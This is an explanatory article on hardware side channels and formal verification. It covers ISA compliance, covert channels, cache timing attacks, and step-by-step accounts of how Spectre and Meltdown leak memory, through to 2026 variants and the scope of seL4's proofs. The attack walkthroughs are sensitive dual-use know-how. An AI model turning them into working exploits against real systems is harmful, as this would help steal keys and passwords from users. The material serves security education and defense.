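# Side channels as behavior outside the abstraction a formal specification covers

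## What a formal specification says about a machine, and what a side channel is

In computer security, a side channel is an unintended flow of information out of a system that is working normally. An attacker measures something that a secret has influenced, such as the time a computation took or the data left in a processor's cache (a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data), and infers the secret from that measurement. People have extracted encryption keys this way from programs running on a different core of the same processor.

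Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that hardware or software meets a specification. Such a proof can be correct and rule out every wrong result even if the system leaks information through a side channel, because a specification describes only some aspects of a machine.

### Specification, implementation and refinement

A functional specification is a formal statement of which results or state changes a system must produce. It does not specify how long these take or what else they affect. For a sorting routine, it might require that the output contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. An implementation is something built to meet the specification, in this case the code that does the sorting. A verifier proves refinement, which means that every behavior of the implementation, described in the specification's terms, is one the specification allows.

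One sorting method compares every pair of items, and another splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. The second is much faster on a long list, but both refine the specification for sorting, because "behavior" here means only the list that goes in and the list that comes out. The specification doesn't cover running time, memory use or heat, so no sorting routine can violate it through them.

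The instruction set architecture (ISA) is the processor specification that software relies on. It defines the registers, the memory and the effect of each instruction. Arm's introduction to its processor designs, *Learn the architecture* (2019), defines an architecture as "a functional specification" and compares it to a contract between hardware and software. The microarchitecture is the way a particular processor implements the ISA. According to Arm, it includes the length of the pipeline (the series of stages through which instructions pass, several at a time), the number and sizes of the caches, and the number of clock cycles each instruction takes. Arm's Cortex-A53 and Cortex-A72 implement the same architecture, so software written to it runs on either without modification. But the A53 has an eight-stage pipeline that handles instructions in program order, while the A72 has fifteen stages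 or more and reorders them.

Designers deliberately leave many implementation details out of a specification. According to the *Introduction* to the RISC-V manual, the designers of this open ISA tried to remove any dependence on features such as cache line size, partly for simplicity and partly to let hardware makers choose how to build their processors. A RISC-V processor may fetch instructions from memory arbitrarily early, before it can determine whether it will need them, and the manual allows for one that tries to read all of main memory at the first opportunity. Some hardware details still affect what a specification must cover. Arm's architecture includes rules about when software must clean up after the caches, since a stale copy can change the value a program reads, but these rules don't cover how long the read takes.

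### What it means for a processor to comply with its ISA

Jan Reineke's *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) gives a precise version of refinement for simple processors. It treats the architecture and the microarchitecture as two state machines that run at different paces.

An architectural state σ holds the contents of the registers and memory, including the program and the program counter, which points to the next instruction. A function ISA maps each state to the state after that instruction executes, so a program's run is a sequence σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, … in which σₖ₊₁ = ISA(σₖ).

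The microarchitecture moves one clock cycle at a time. Each of its states s has an architectural part, written arch(s), and a microarchitectural part, which includes the state of the caches and predictors. A function IMPL maps each state to the next cycle's state, giving a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … that is usually much longer than the architecture's run for the same program.

To compare the runs, one needs to know when an instruction has taken effect. Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2023), in *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts*, from whom Reineke takes the definition, introduced a retirement predicate φ for this. It holds in the cycles in which an instruction retires, meaning that its changes to the architectural state become visible. Let t₁, t₂, … be those cycles, and count the start as t₀ = 0. The processor complies with its ISA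 if, from every starting state, two conditions hold:

- arch(s) at cycle tₖ equals σₖ, for every k. The architectural states seen at retirement match the ISA's sequence exactly.
- In any cycle where φ does not hold, arch(s) is the same as in the cycle before. Nothing architectural changes between retirements.

The definition suits processors that retire at most one instruction per cycle, in order. It forbids a processor from getting stuck, since a run that stopped retiring instructions would fall short of the ISA's sequence. But it uses the cycle numbers tₖ only to select which states to compare, so the gaps between successive cycle numbers can be any finite length and can depend on the data.

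### A small processor with a variable-time division

Reineke illustrates this with a toy ISA that has two instructions. Load immediate, `li`, puts a constant into a register. Division, `div R3, R1, R2`, divides the value in R1 by the value in R2 and stores the result in R3. The example comes from Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors*. They also define the result of division by zero as −1, following RISC-V, which sets every bit of the quotient to 1, the representation of −1 as a signed integer.

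The processor that implements this ISA has a two-stage pipeline. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes one cycle, and executing a load takes one more. Executing a division takes 32 cycles, unless the divisor is 0 or 1, in which case the division unit returns the answer in one cycle without doing the division. The fetch stage waits while a division is running.

A processor runs the program `li R1, 6`, then `li R2, 7`, then `div R3, R1, R2`. It fetches the first load in cycle 1 and retires it in cycle 2, setting R1 to 6. The second load retires in cycle 3, setting R2 to 7. The division occupies the execute stage from cycle 4 to cycle 35. The registers don't change in cycles 4 to 34, and in cycle 35 R3 becomes 0, the whole-number part of 6/7. The three retirements produce the three states that the ISA prescribes, in the right order, with no architectural change between them.

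The fetch stage advances a counter as soon as it has loaded an instruction, before that instruction retires. If that counter were the architectural program counter, the second condition would fail. The example processor in Wang and colleagues' 2023 paper avoids this by keeping a separate fetch counter and deriving the architectural program counter from it. With the same arrangement, the processor here complies with its ISA.

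Now suppose that R2 already holds a secret when the program starts, and the program consists of the division alone. With 6 in R1, its runs look like this:

| Secret divisor in R2 | Result in R3 | Cycles until the division retires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 33 |
| 7 | 0 | 33 |
| 8 | 0 | 33 |

The ISA determines the middle column but not the last one. An attacker who cannot read any register, but can see when instructions retire, learns only whether the divisor is one of the two special values. Divisions by 7 and by 8 take the same time, the number in R1 doesn't affect the timing, and a division by 1 takes exactly as long as a load.

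How much the timing reveals depends on the program. If the divisor is a random 32-bit number, the short time occurs about once in two billion runs, and the long time rules out only two values. But if a program adds 1 to a secret bit and divides by the sum, the divisor is 1 or 2, and a single measurement reveals the bit. A division unit that took 32 cycles for every divisor would close this leak. It would also comply with the same ISA, so proving compliance doesn't show whether a design has the leak.

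Real processors behave much like the toy. In Ibex, an open-source RISC-V core, a division stalls the pipeline for 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 and 37 cycles otherwise, according to Ibex's *Pipeline Details*. The OpenHW Foundation's *Pipeline Details* gives a range of 3 to 35 cycles for another core, the CV32E40P. The time depends on the number of leading zeros in the binary divisor, so it roughly indicates the divisor's size. None of this violates the ISA. RISC-V's *Zkt Extension* (2024), which lists instructions whose timing must not depend on their data, notes that cryptographers typically assume division to be variable-time anyway. Ibex's *Security Features* describes a control bit that, among other things, removes the early finish on division by zero, which changes how long the division takes but not the quotient.

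Software can also cause leaks. Reineke gives the example of a program that waits 1 second if a secret is true and 100 seconds if it is false. It leaks the secret on any reasonable processor, however carefully the division unit is designed.

### Confinement and the kinds of channel

The study of such leaks goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which imagines a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else. The operating system can stop the service from accessing data it has no right to. The confinement problem is to stop the service from passing data it legitimately received to the service's owner. Lampson pointed out that such a leak is worse than an ordinary malfunction because it generally leaves no sign, whereas a wrong answer gives the customer evidence that something failed.

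Some of the ways to leak data on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing it to a file in the owner's directory or encoding it in the bill, but others are much less so. Many systems don't let a program open a file for reading while another program has it open for writing. The service can signal a 1 by holding a file open and a 0 by leaving it closed, and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file and checking for an error. With two more files to signal "bit ready" and "bit received", the two programs can pass any amount of data. The service needs only permission to read files that its owner can write. It can also vary how much it computes relative to how much it uses the disk, while another program measures the resulting changes in the system's speed. That signal is noisy, but Lampson observed that suitable coding makes transmission reliable as long as the effect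 is not zero.

Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for routes not intended for carrying information at all, like the load on the system, and put stored data such as the file locks in a separate class. Usage has shifted since. As Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, recounts, people now count both as covert channels. The definitions in use today run roughly as Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, give them. They speak of security domains, groups of programs that the system must isolate from other groups:

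- A covert channel is a flow of information over a mechanism not meant for communication, with a sender that cooperates. Since both ends collude, it shows the most that a given mechanism can carry.
- A side channel has an unwitting sender, the victim, which leaks information through its normal operation.
- A storage channel works through stored state that the sender changes and the receiver later reads. The file locks are an example.
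- In a timing channel, the receiver learns from how long something takes, so both sides need some common notion of time.

The same division unit can provide a side channel or a covert channel, depending on whether the program leaks information deliberately. If a program divides by a secret in the course of its ordinary work, an observer with a clock has a side channel. If a malicious program chooses divisors of 1 and 2 to encode a message, it has a covert channel. Both are timing channels. The distinction between storage and timing channels is less clear than their definitions suggest. Millen mentions a channel through the position of a disk's arm that specialists could not agree how to classify.

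Attackers also differ in what they can measure. Some see only a program's total running time, possibly over a network. Others share the machine with the victim and time their own memory accesses to learn what the victim has disturbed. Reineke assumes a stronger attacker who follows the victim's execution cycle by cycle.

Lampson thought confinement was possible in principle. The customer would specify everything the confined program feeds into the bill and into covert channels such as the system load, and the operating system would enforce that specification, slowing the program down or generating pointless disk accesses where necessary. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarize Steven Lipner's 1975 reply as saying that closing storage channels adds little overhead, while closing time-based ones seems to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson conceded a more basic difficulty,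 which is that someone has to list the channels before blocking them. He doubted that any rigorous way existed to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

All this effort aims at noninterference, the property that changing the secrets changes nothing an observer can see. Whether a system has it depends on the observer. Suppose R2 and R3 are secret in the division example. An observer who can read only R1 sees the same value whatever the divisor is, so the program satisfies noninterference for that observer. The same program on the same processor violates it for an observer who can also see when the division retires.

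None of these leaks requires a malfunction. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* says that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Millen had just proved that an experimental secure kernel for the PDP-11/45 computer satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of access rules meant to keep classified data from reaching programs with a lower clearance, when the kernel's designer explained in a meeting how a high-level program could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but access control models of that kind did not account for covert channels, just as the toy ISA does not include clock cycles.

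## How caches, Spectre and Meltdown leak secrets from processors that compute correctly

The toy division unit reveals little about a random divisor, but small timing differences can reveal a whole encryption key if a program uses the same key many times. Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed how to recover such a key from running times alone.

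### Recovering a key from running times

Kocher's main example is the calculation of yˣ mod n, the remainder after dividing yˣ by n. Several encryption systems perform it with a secret exponent x and a number y that an eavesdropper can see. A simple program works through x one bit at a time, squaring an intermediate result for every bit and also doing a multiplication if the bit is 1. The time a multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved.

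Suppose the attacker already knows the first few bits of x. For each y they have observed, they can repeat the victim's calculation up to that point and work out how long the next multiplication would take. If the next bit is 1, the victim's total time tends to be longer for values of y that make this multiplication slow. If the bit is 0, the victim skips the multiplication and there is no such relationship. The attacker can therefore work out the bit, then use the same measurements to find the next one.

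To decide between two guesses, the attacker subtracts the time predicted under each from the measured totals and picks the guess whose remainders vary less. Subtracting the correct prediction removes a source of variation, whereas subtracting a wrong one adds variation. Kocher estimated the chance of picking the right guess for the next step as Φ(√(j / (2(w − b)))), where j is the number of measurements, w the number of steps in the calculation, b the number of steps guessed so far, and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 250 measurements, 127 steps and b = 1, this gives 0.84. In his test on a 120-MHz Pentium, the method picked the right guess in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88.5%. It worked even though the multiplication times varied by only about 1%, with a mean of 1,168 microseconds and a standard deviation of 12. The attacker can also usually detect a wrong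 guess later, because every prediction based on it fails to match the measurements.

Adding random delays is a weak defense because the attacker can average them out with more measurements. Kocher recommended blinding, in which the program multiplies y by a random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker then doesn't know which numbers the program is multiplying and can't predict how long the multiplications will take.

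Kocher listed reasons why running times vary with the data, including skipped steps, variable-time instructions and cache hits. Caches turned out to be especially useful to attackers because programs share them.

### How a cache reveals which addresses a program used

Fetching a value from main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles. A cache shortens the wait for recently used data, which it stores in fixed-size blocks called lines, typically 64 bytes long. If a program loads a value whose line is in the cache (a hit), the value arrives quickly. Otherwise (a miss), the processor fetches the whole line from memory and keeps it in the cache, often evicting another line to make room. The time a load takes therefore depends on earlier memory accesses, including those by other programs. The ISA specifies only that a load puts the value at a given address into a given register, which happens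 on both hits and misses.

The difference in load time between cache and memory is easy to measure. In *FLUSH+RELOAD* (2014), Yarom and Falkner timed 100,000 loads from the fastest cache and 100,000 from memory on an Intel Core i5-3470. Nearly all the cache loads took 44 cycles, including measurement overhead. Over 98% of the memory loads took between 270 and 290 cycles, and none took fewer than 200.

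The Flush+Reload attack requires memory that both the attacker and the victim can read. Operating systems routinely create such memory by keeping a single copy of a library that several programs use. The attacker flushes a line of this memory with an instruction that removes it from all the caches, waits for the victim to run, then loads the line again and times the load. If the load is fast, the victim probably accessed the line in the meantime. The attacker and victim can run on different cores, because the cores share the largest cache.

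Suppose a program uses a secret byte i as an index into a shared table of 256 entries. Each entry takes four bytes and the table starts at the beginning of a cache line, so it fills 16 lines of 64 bytes, with 16 entries in each. If i is 167, the program reads the entry that starts 668 bytes into the table. That entry is in line 10, counting from 0, because 668 = 10 × 64 + 28.

The attacker flushes all 16 lines, lets the program run and times a load from each line. Line 10 is now in the shared cache, which is 22 to 39 cycles slower than the fastest cache, so loading it takes about 66 to 83 cycles. The other lines take 270 or more. Yarom and Falkner's 120-cycle boundary between hits and misses easily separates these times. The attacker concludes that i is between 160 and 175, and has learned the first four bits of 167, which is 10100111 in binary.

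Flush+Reload reveals all of an address except its six lowest bits, which give the position within a 64-byte line. In this example, two of the hidden bits select a byte within an entry and the other four belong to i. With 32-byte lines, as in a similar example by Reineke, only five address bits would stay hidden and the attacker would learn five bits of i.

Prime+Probe doesn't require shared memory. Each line of memory can go only into a small group of places in the cache, called a set. The attacker fills some sets with their own data, lets the victim run, and then times how long it takes to load that data again. A slow load means something has evicted part of the attacker's data, probably because the victim used a line belonging to the same set. In the i5-3470, the fastest data cache has 64 sets of eight lines, and bits 6 to 11 of an address (counting from 0) determine the set. Prime+Probe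 on this cache reveals only those six bits of the victim's address, and any other activity in the same set can cause a false alarm.

Partial information of this kind is often enough to recover a key. Osvik, Shamir and Tromer (2005), in *Cache attacks and countermeasures*, recovered the full key of an encrypted Linux disk partition after 800 writes to it, which took 65 milliseconds. Yarom and Falkner watched the cache lines that held the instructions of GnuPG, an encryption program. GnuPG performed the same kind of exponentiation that Kocher had studied, and they could see each squaring and multiplication as it happened. From a single signature or decryption, they recovered an average of 98.7% of the secret key's bits when attacker and victim shared an operating system, and 96.7% when they ran in separate virtual machines.

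Cryptographers responded with constant-time programming, in which branches, memory addresses and the inputs to variable-time instructions do not depend on secrets. A constant-time version of the table lookup could read all 256 entries every time and keep only the one it needs. Fast processors also execute instructions the program does not call for, but reasoning about which addresses a program uses normally assumes that they don't.

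### Spectre: reading past a check that the program performs correctly

Programs often decide what to do next by testing a value. If the value has to come from memory, a fast processor doesn't wait for it. Its branch predictor guesses the outcome of the test from past behavior, and the processor executes instructions along the predicted path. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and resumes from the correct point. Instructions that a processor executes ahead of time and then discards are called transient.

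*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that attackers can use transient instructions to read a program's secrets. The first variant exploits a bounds check. Suppose a function accepts a number x from an untrusted caller and checks that x is less than the length of an array A. If it is, the function reads the byte A[x], multiplies it by 256 and uses the product as a position in a second array, B. The check ensures that the function never uses anything outside A when it looks up A[x].

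Somewhere else in the program's memory is a secret byte with the value 167. The attacker picks an x so large that A[x] would refer to that byte. They also arrange for the length of A to be missing from the cache, for example by filling the cache with other data, so that the check takes a long time. Finally, they flush B from the cache. The attack then runs as follows:

| Step | Registers and memory, which the ISA describes | Predictor, cache and temporary results, which it does not |
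|---|---|---|
| The attacker calls the function several times with valid values of x | Every call gives the correct result | The predictor comes to favor the path on which x passes the check |
| The attacker calls it with the oversized x | Nothing changes while the length of A is on its way from memory | The predictor selects the path on which x passes |
| The processor reads A[x] ahead of time | No change | A temporary register holds 167 |
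| It reads B at position 167 × 256 = 42,752 | No change | The line at that position enters the cache |
| The length arrives and x fails the check | The function continues as if it had read neither array | The processor discards the temporary results, but the line stays in the cache |
| The attacker times a load from B at every multiple of 256 | All 256 loads return the normal contents of B | The load at position 42,752 is fast and the others are slow |

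Multiplying by 256 puts each possible byte value on a different cache line, so the attacker learns all eight bits. By changing x, they can read the rest of the victim's memory byte by byte. If they don't have access to B, they can use Prime+Probe instead.

The function never returns a wrong result. Reineke's definition of ISA compliance covers simpler processors than these, but it shows why the ISA doesn't rule out the attack. The definition compares architectural states only when instructions retire, and transient instructions never retire.

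In the earlier cache attacks, the victim used the secret to choose an address, but here the function as written never touches the secret byte. The usual defenses against cache attacks don't stop Spectre, because they cover only the instructions a program is supposed to execute. The processor can also execute many instructions before it detects its mistake. On one laptop, the attack still worked with 188 simple instructions between the check and the two reads.

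Spectre also undermines programming languages that rely on bounds checks for safety. Web browsers run JavaScript from untrusted sites and use such checks to confine it. Kocher and colleagues wrote a JavaScript program that read private memory of the Chrome process it ran in. Chrome had already made its clock less precise to prevent timing attacks, so they had a second thread count down continuously and used the count as a clock. *Foundations for Speculative Side Channels*, a dissertation from UC San Diego, argues more generally that speculative execution destroys properties such as memory safety, because those properties depend on instructions running in sequence.

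A second variant exploits indirect branches, jumps whose destination the program works out as it runs. The processor predicts these destinations from earlier jumps. On the chips that Kocher and colleagues examined most closely, the predictor did not distinguish between programs, so an attacker could train the predictor with jumps in their own program. The victim program would then transiently jump to an address the attacker chose, where the victim's own code contained a sequence of instructions suitable for leaking memory. Attackers can search for such a sequence in the megabytes of shared library code that ordinary programs contain.

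The team confirmed Spectre on Intel's Ivy Bridge, Haswell and Skylake processors, AMD's Ryzen, and several Arm-based phone processors from Samsung and Qualcomm. Their unoptimized demonstration of the first variant read about 10 kilobytes per second on an Intel Core i7-4650U.

### Meltdown: using forbidden data before the fault takes effect

Spectre makes a victim program leak data that it has permission to read. Meltdown allowed any program to read, without permission, memory belonging to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

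When *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) described the attack, the major operating systems still included the kernel's memory in every program's address range, which made switching between a program and the kernel faster. A permission bit marked each page of kernel memory, typically 4,096 bytes, as off limits to programs. If a program tried to read one of these pages, the processor raised an exception and the program didn't get the value. Linux and OS X also mapped all of the machine's physical memory into the kernel's range, so anyone who could read kernel memory could also read every other program's data.

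Meltdown gets around the permission bit as follows:

1. The attacker's program loads a byte from a kernel address. The processor fetches the byte and checks the permission bit in parallel. On a vulnerable processor, the byte reaches a temporary register, and later instructions can start using it, before the failed check has any effect. The register that the ISA describes hasn't changed.
2. A transient instruction multiplies the byte by 4,096, and another loads from that position in an array that the attacker owns. This puts one line of the array into the cache, again without changing anything the ISA describes.
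3. The original load reaches the point where it would retire, and the processor raises the exception. It discards the byte and everything computed from it. According to the ISA, a program has tried to read forbidden memory and failed. The line is still in the cache.
4. The attacker uses Flush+Reload to time a load from each of the 256 possible positions. The fast one reveals the byte.

The factor of 4,096 puts each possible value on a separate page. Processors often load nearby lines in advance, but Intel's don't do so across page boundaries, so the spacing avoids false hits.

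For the attack to work, the second load has to start before the processor handles the exception. If it starts too late, the temporary register may contain zero instead of the secret, so the program tries again whenever it sees a zero. The program also has to keep running after the exception, which would normally end it. It can register a handler with the operating system, or it can use TSX, an Intel extension that groups instructions into a transaction and undoes all of them if one fails, without raising the exception.

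Lipp and colleagues measured speed and accuracy by leaking 12 megabytes of known kernel data on an Intel Core i7-6700K. They read 123 kilobytes per second with a 0.03% error rate using an exception handler, and 503 kilobytes per second with a 0.02% error rate using TSX. They also recovered passwords saved in Firefox and broke the isolation between containers, which cheaper hosting companies use to keep customers apart.

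Meltdown needs a processor that passes data on before the permission fault takes effect, which is a narrower condition than running ahead of a check. Unlike Spectre, it does not need suitable code in the victim program, since the attacker supplies every instruction, and it does not have to mislead a branch predictor. The researchers reproduced Meltdown on nine Intel processors, including some in cloud servers at Amazon and DigitalOcean, and reported that it worked on Intel designs going back to at least 2010. They could not leak any kernel memory on AMD and Arm chips, but those chips did execute instructions past an illegal memory access, and the researchers thought a faster version of the attack might succeed.

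### Is Meltdown a hardware bug?

On January 3, 2018, Intel rejected reports that a "bug" or "flaw" in its products had caused the attacks. It said the affected devices were operating as designed. This view is well supported if the ISA is the standard, because the program never receives the forbidden value in a register and the exception occurs as documented. Lipp and colleagues wrote that the security problem appears only in the microarchitecture, not at the architectural level.

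Nevertheless, they called Meltdown a bug and located its root cause in the hardware. Kocher and colleagues described it as a privilege escalation vulnerability specific to Intel. The case for calling it a bug rests on the purpose of the permission bit. Hardware makers recommended the bit for protecting the kernel, and operating system developers relied on it for that. The bit doesn't serve this purpose if it keeps a value out of a register but still lets a program learn the value.

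So the disagreement is mostly about which specification should apply. The vulnerable processors met the written specification, which bars a program from receiving forbidden data, but violated an unwritten requirement that the program must not learn that data at all. The results on AMD's chips support this reading, because the attack failed on them even though they implement the same x86 instruction set as Intel's. As with the division unit, the leak depended on the implementation.

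Spectre is harder to call a bug in any particular chip, because no hardware permission check fails. The processor predicts the outcome of a test in software, as nearly all fast processors do. Kocher and colleagues argued that the lasting solution was to update ISAs to specify what a processor may and may not leak.

"Spectre Attacks: Exploiting Speculative Execution" gives an example of a gap in a processor's documentation. Programmers can slow speculation down with serializing instructions, which make the processor finish earlier work before it continues. According to Intel's manual, these constrain speculative execution because the processor discards the results of instructions it ran speculatively. The processor also discards those results during a Spectre attack, but the line they loaded stays in the cache. Another instruction, `lfence`, stopped the attack in tests, though its definition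 didn't guarantee this. After reading a draft of the paper, Intel's engineers said they would revise the definition to specify that `lfence` blocks speculative execution.

### Fixes and what they cost

The quickest fix for Meltdown was to remove the kernel's memory from the address space of ordinary programs. A patch called KAISER already did this. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) recounts that KAISER was originally designed to stop side-channel attacks that reveal where the kernel is in memory. With KAISER installed, a kernel address doesn't lead to any data, so the transient instructions have nothing to use. Lipp and colleagues confirmed that this blocked their attack on Linux, except in a few small regions that x86 processors require to stay accessible. Linux adopted the patch under the name kernel page-table isolation, and Windows and Apple's systems introduced similar changes.

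The slowdown depends on how often a program calls the kernel, because each call now switches to a different set of address tables. KAISER's developers measured an overhead of 0.28% in 2017. In early 2018 Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, estimated that the company's cloud servers would slow down by 0.1% to 6%.

Hardware can remove the cause. Lipp and colleagues considered making the processor finish the permission check before it fetches the data, but expected this to slow down every load. They preferred to reserve one half of the address range for the kernel, so that the processor could recognize a forbidden address immediately with very little expected effect on performance. Arm's architecture has begun to regulate transient instructions through an optional feature, FEAT_CSV3, which restricts what a processor may do with data it has loaded speculatively despite a permission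 fault. According to *CCX* (2026), a paper on running protected Intel programs on Arm hardware, Arm requires the feature on its confidential computing platforms.

Spectre has no comparably simple fix. A compiler could insert a blocking instruction after every branch, but Kocher and colleagues expected this to slow programs severely. Protecting only the cryptographic code isn't enough, since an attacker can exploit any vulnerable code in the same process. For indirect branches, the processor would have to discard or separate its predictions when it switches between programs, and at the time no ISA defined a way to do that. Operating systems and processor makers have since added several such mechanisms. (A kernel can also flush or partition caches between programs, which makes the traces harder to read.)

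Keeping speculative loads out of the cache until the processor knows they are needed would not be enough to stop Spectre, because transient instructions affect more than the cache. For example, a transient multiplication may occupy the multiplier for a time that depends on a secret, which delays the next multiplication by a measurable amount. Kocher and colleagues listed other possible channels, including contention on the memory bus and the state of the branch predictor, and concluded that virtually any observable effect of speculative execution can leak information. They hadn't needed or tried most of these channels, so the list is a prediction about what attackers could do if they couldn't use the cache.

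### Transient-execution attacks through 2026

Researchers soon found that other parts of the processor leak in similar ways. *Foreshadow* (2018) extracted keys from Intel's SGX enclaves, regions of memory that even the operating system should not be able to read. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) used the store buffer, which holds values on their way to memory, to recover data that the kernel had recently written. Spectre itself had also broadened by 2021, when *SoK*, a survey of software defenses, included wrong predictions about the flow of data, such as whether two addresses refer to the same place, as well as about which instruction comes next.

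Much of the later work attacks the fixes. In 2022, Branch History Injection got around hardware defenses against the indirect-branch variant of Spectre. The same year, Retbleed showed that return instructions, which end a function and go back to its caller, could be exploited in much the same way as other indirect branches. The Retbleed paper measured the overhead of the resulting patches at 14% on AMD processors and 39% on Intel's, far more than most estimates for kernel page-table isolation. Attacks presented at a 2025 conference succeed even after the processor executes a barrier meant to discard its branch predictions.

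In August 2026, two researchers at MIT, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan, got past a Linux defense called Safe RET. The processor predicts where a return instruction will go. Just before the kernel returns from a function, Safe RET clears any predictions an attacker may have planted. But there is a gap of two instructions between the clearing and the return. Trujillo and Yan timed a hardware interrupt to arrive in that gap, so that the code handling the interrupt would disturb the predictions again. They also evicted the Safe RET instructions from the cache, which made the gap last longer.

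*快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that the attack read kernel memory on a Ryzen 7 4700G at 5.47 bytes per second with 92% accuracy. In five of ten attempts, it found and read the file where Linux stores scrambled versions of passwords, called hashes, taking 18 minutes on average. The attack is about 90,000 times slower than Meltdown was in 2018, but the password file is small enough that the speed hardly matters. The attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine. AMD said that processors from Zen 1 to Zen 4 were affected, although the researchers had demonstrated the full attack only on Zen 2. The Linux kernel now includes a patch. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, reports that the researchers also got around eIBRS, Intel's hardware defense against planted branch predictions,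 and that Intel paid them a bounty rather than issue a fix.

Another attack, Branch Target Reuse, from the research group VUSec, followed in September (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). It targets just-in-time compilers, which translate programs into machine code while they run and are found in browsers, language runtimes and operating system kernels. *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the attack can leak the password hash of a Linux administrator account within minutes. *CCX* concludes that absolute statements about protection from attacks like these are nearly impossible, because most modern hardware countermeasures have proved insufficient over time.

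Newer processor families have the same weakness. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center and KU Leuven tested fast RISC-V processors from SiFive and T-Head and found that all the major variants of Spectre worked on them. On one T-Head chip, they read arbitrary kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. These chips execute instructions speculatively in much the same way as Intel's and Arm's. Existing software defenses don't transfer directly, partly because RISC-V designs vary so much and software has no standard way to detect how the chip it runs on behaves.

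## What the seL4 proofs establish and which channels they leave out

seL4 is an operating system kernel with machine-checked proofs that its code follows its specification and, on several types of processor, that it stops programs from learning each other's secrets. Its developers still had to patch it against Meltdown and Spectre in 2018. The patches didn't contradict the proofs, because the specification covers memory and registers but not caches or running time.

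seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only what has to run with full hardware privileges, such as memory protection, threads and communication between programs. Device drivers and file systems run on top of it as ordinary programs. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, it has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in mainstream operating systems, and it runs in electric cars and national security systems. A program can use an object, such as a page of memory or another thread, only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability combines a reference to the object with a set of access rights. The kernel stores all capabilities itself, so programs can't forge them.

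### The chain of proofs

The central theorem is functional correctness, which connects the kernel's C code to an abstract specification. The specification is a state machine, written in the logic of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that defines what each system call does to memory, registers and the kernel's objects. Let exec(M, s, e) be the set of observable states that a machine M can reach from a state s through a sequence of events e. If A is the specification and C the implementation, the theorem is that

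exec(C, s, e) ⊆ exec(A, s, e) for all s and e.

The seL4 proof shows that the C code refines the abstract specification. The team finished it on July 29, 2009. According to Heiser, the proof took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools, and has 200,000 lines for about 8,500 lines of C. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since.

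A kernel can meet this standard and still be insecure if its specification is insecure. In *Provable Security*, Klein, Murray and colleagues describe two security holes they found in seL4 after the functional proof was complete. One let a program turn a read-only capability for a thread into a read-write one, and the other let a nominally read-only capability authorize a change. Both holes were in the specification, which the C code implemented correctly. The team removed them by simplifying the kernel's interface, and adapting the functional proof took less than a person-week.

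Three more theorems extend the chain:

- Integrity means that a program can change only what its capabilities allow. microkerneldude's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* (2021) adds that the kernel won't write to forbidden memory on the program's behalf either.
- Confidentiality means that a program can't learn information from another security domain without authorization.
- Binary correctness means that the machine code behaves as the C code does in the functional proof, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

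The developers proved integrity and confidentiality for the abstract specification, and functional correctness carries both over to the C code. (Refinement doesn't preserve secrecy in general, so the confidentiality proof needed extra work.)

Which theorems hold depends on the processor. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists most of them. Heiser (2021) announced the binary proof for RISC-V in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in the second half of 2026.

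| Processor type | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No |

All of these proofs are for a single core. seL4 has no confidentiality theorem for x86, the architecture of the Intel chips that Meltdown affected.

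### The 2013 proof of confidentiality

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), gave the first confidentiality proof for the seL4 kernel, covering its 8,830 lines of C at the time. They divided the system into partitions, each with its own programs, memory and kernel objects. They assumed that all programs are malicious, work together and know the entire system except the contents of other partitions.

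A policy defines which partitions may send information to which others. It can allow information to flow from a network card's driver to a firewall and from the firewall to a database, but not directly from the driver to the database. A noninterference property that can handle such policies is called intransitive. Murray and colleagues proved a variant that hides a partition's contents from the others but not how much time it gets, because the schedule is fixed in advance.

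They reduced this property to a condition on single steps, where a step is everything that happens between one timer tick and the next. Write s ∼ₚ t if states s and t agree on everything that partition p is able to read. Now take any two reachable states s and t such that:

- s ∼ₚ t;
- s and t agree on the scheduler's state, so the same partition is running in both;
- if the policy lets the running partition send to p, then s and t also agree on everything the running partition can read.

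After one step from each, the new states s′ and t′ must satisfy s′ ∼ₚ t′.

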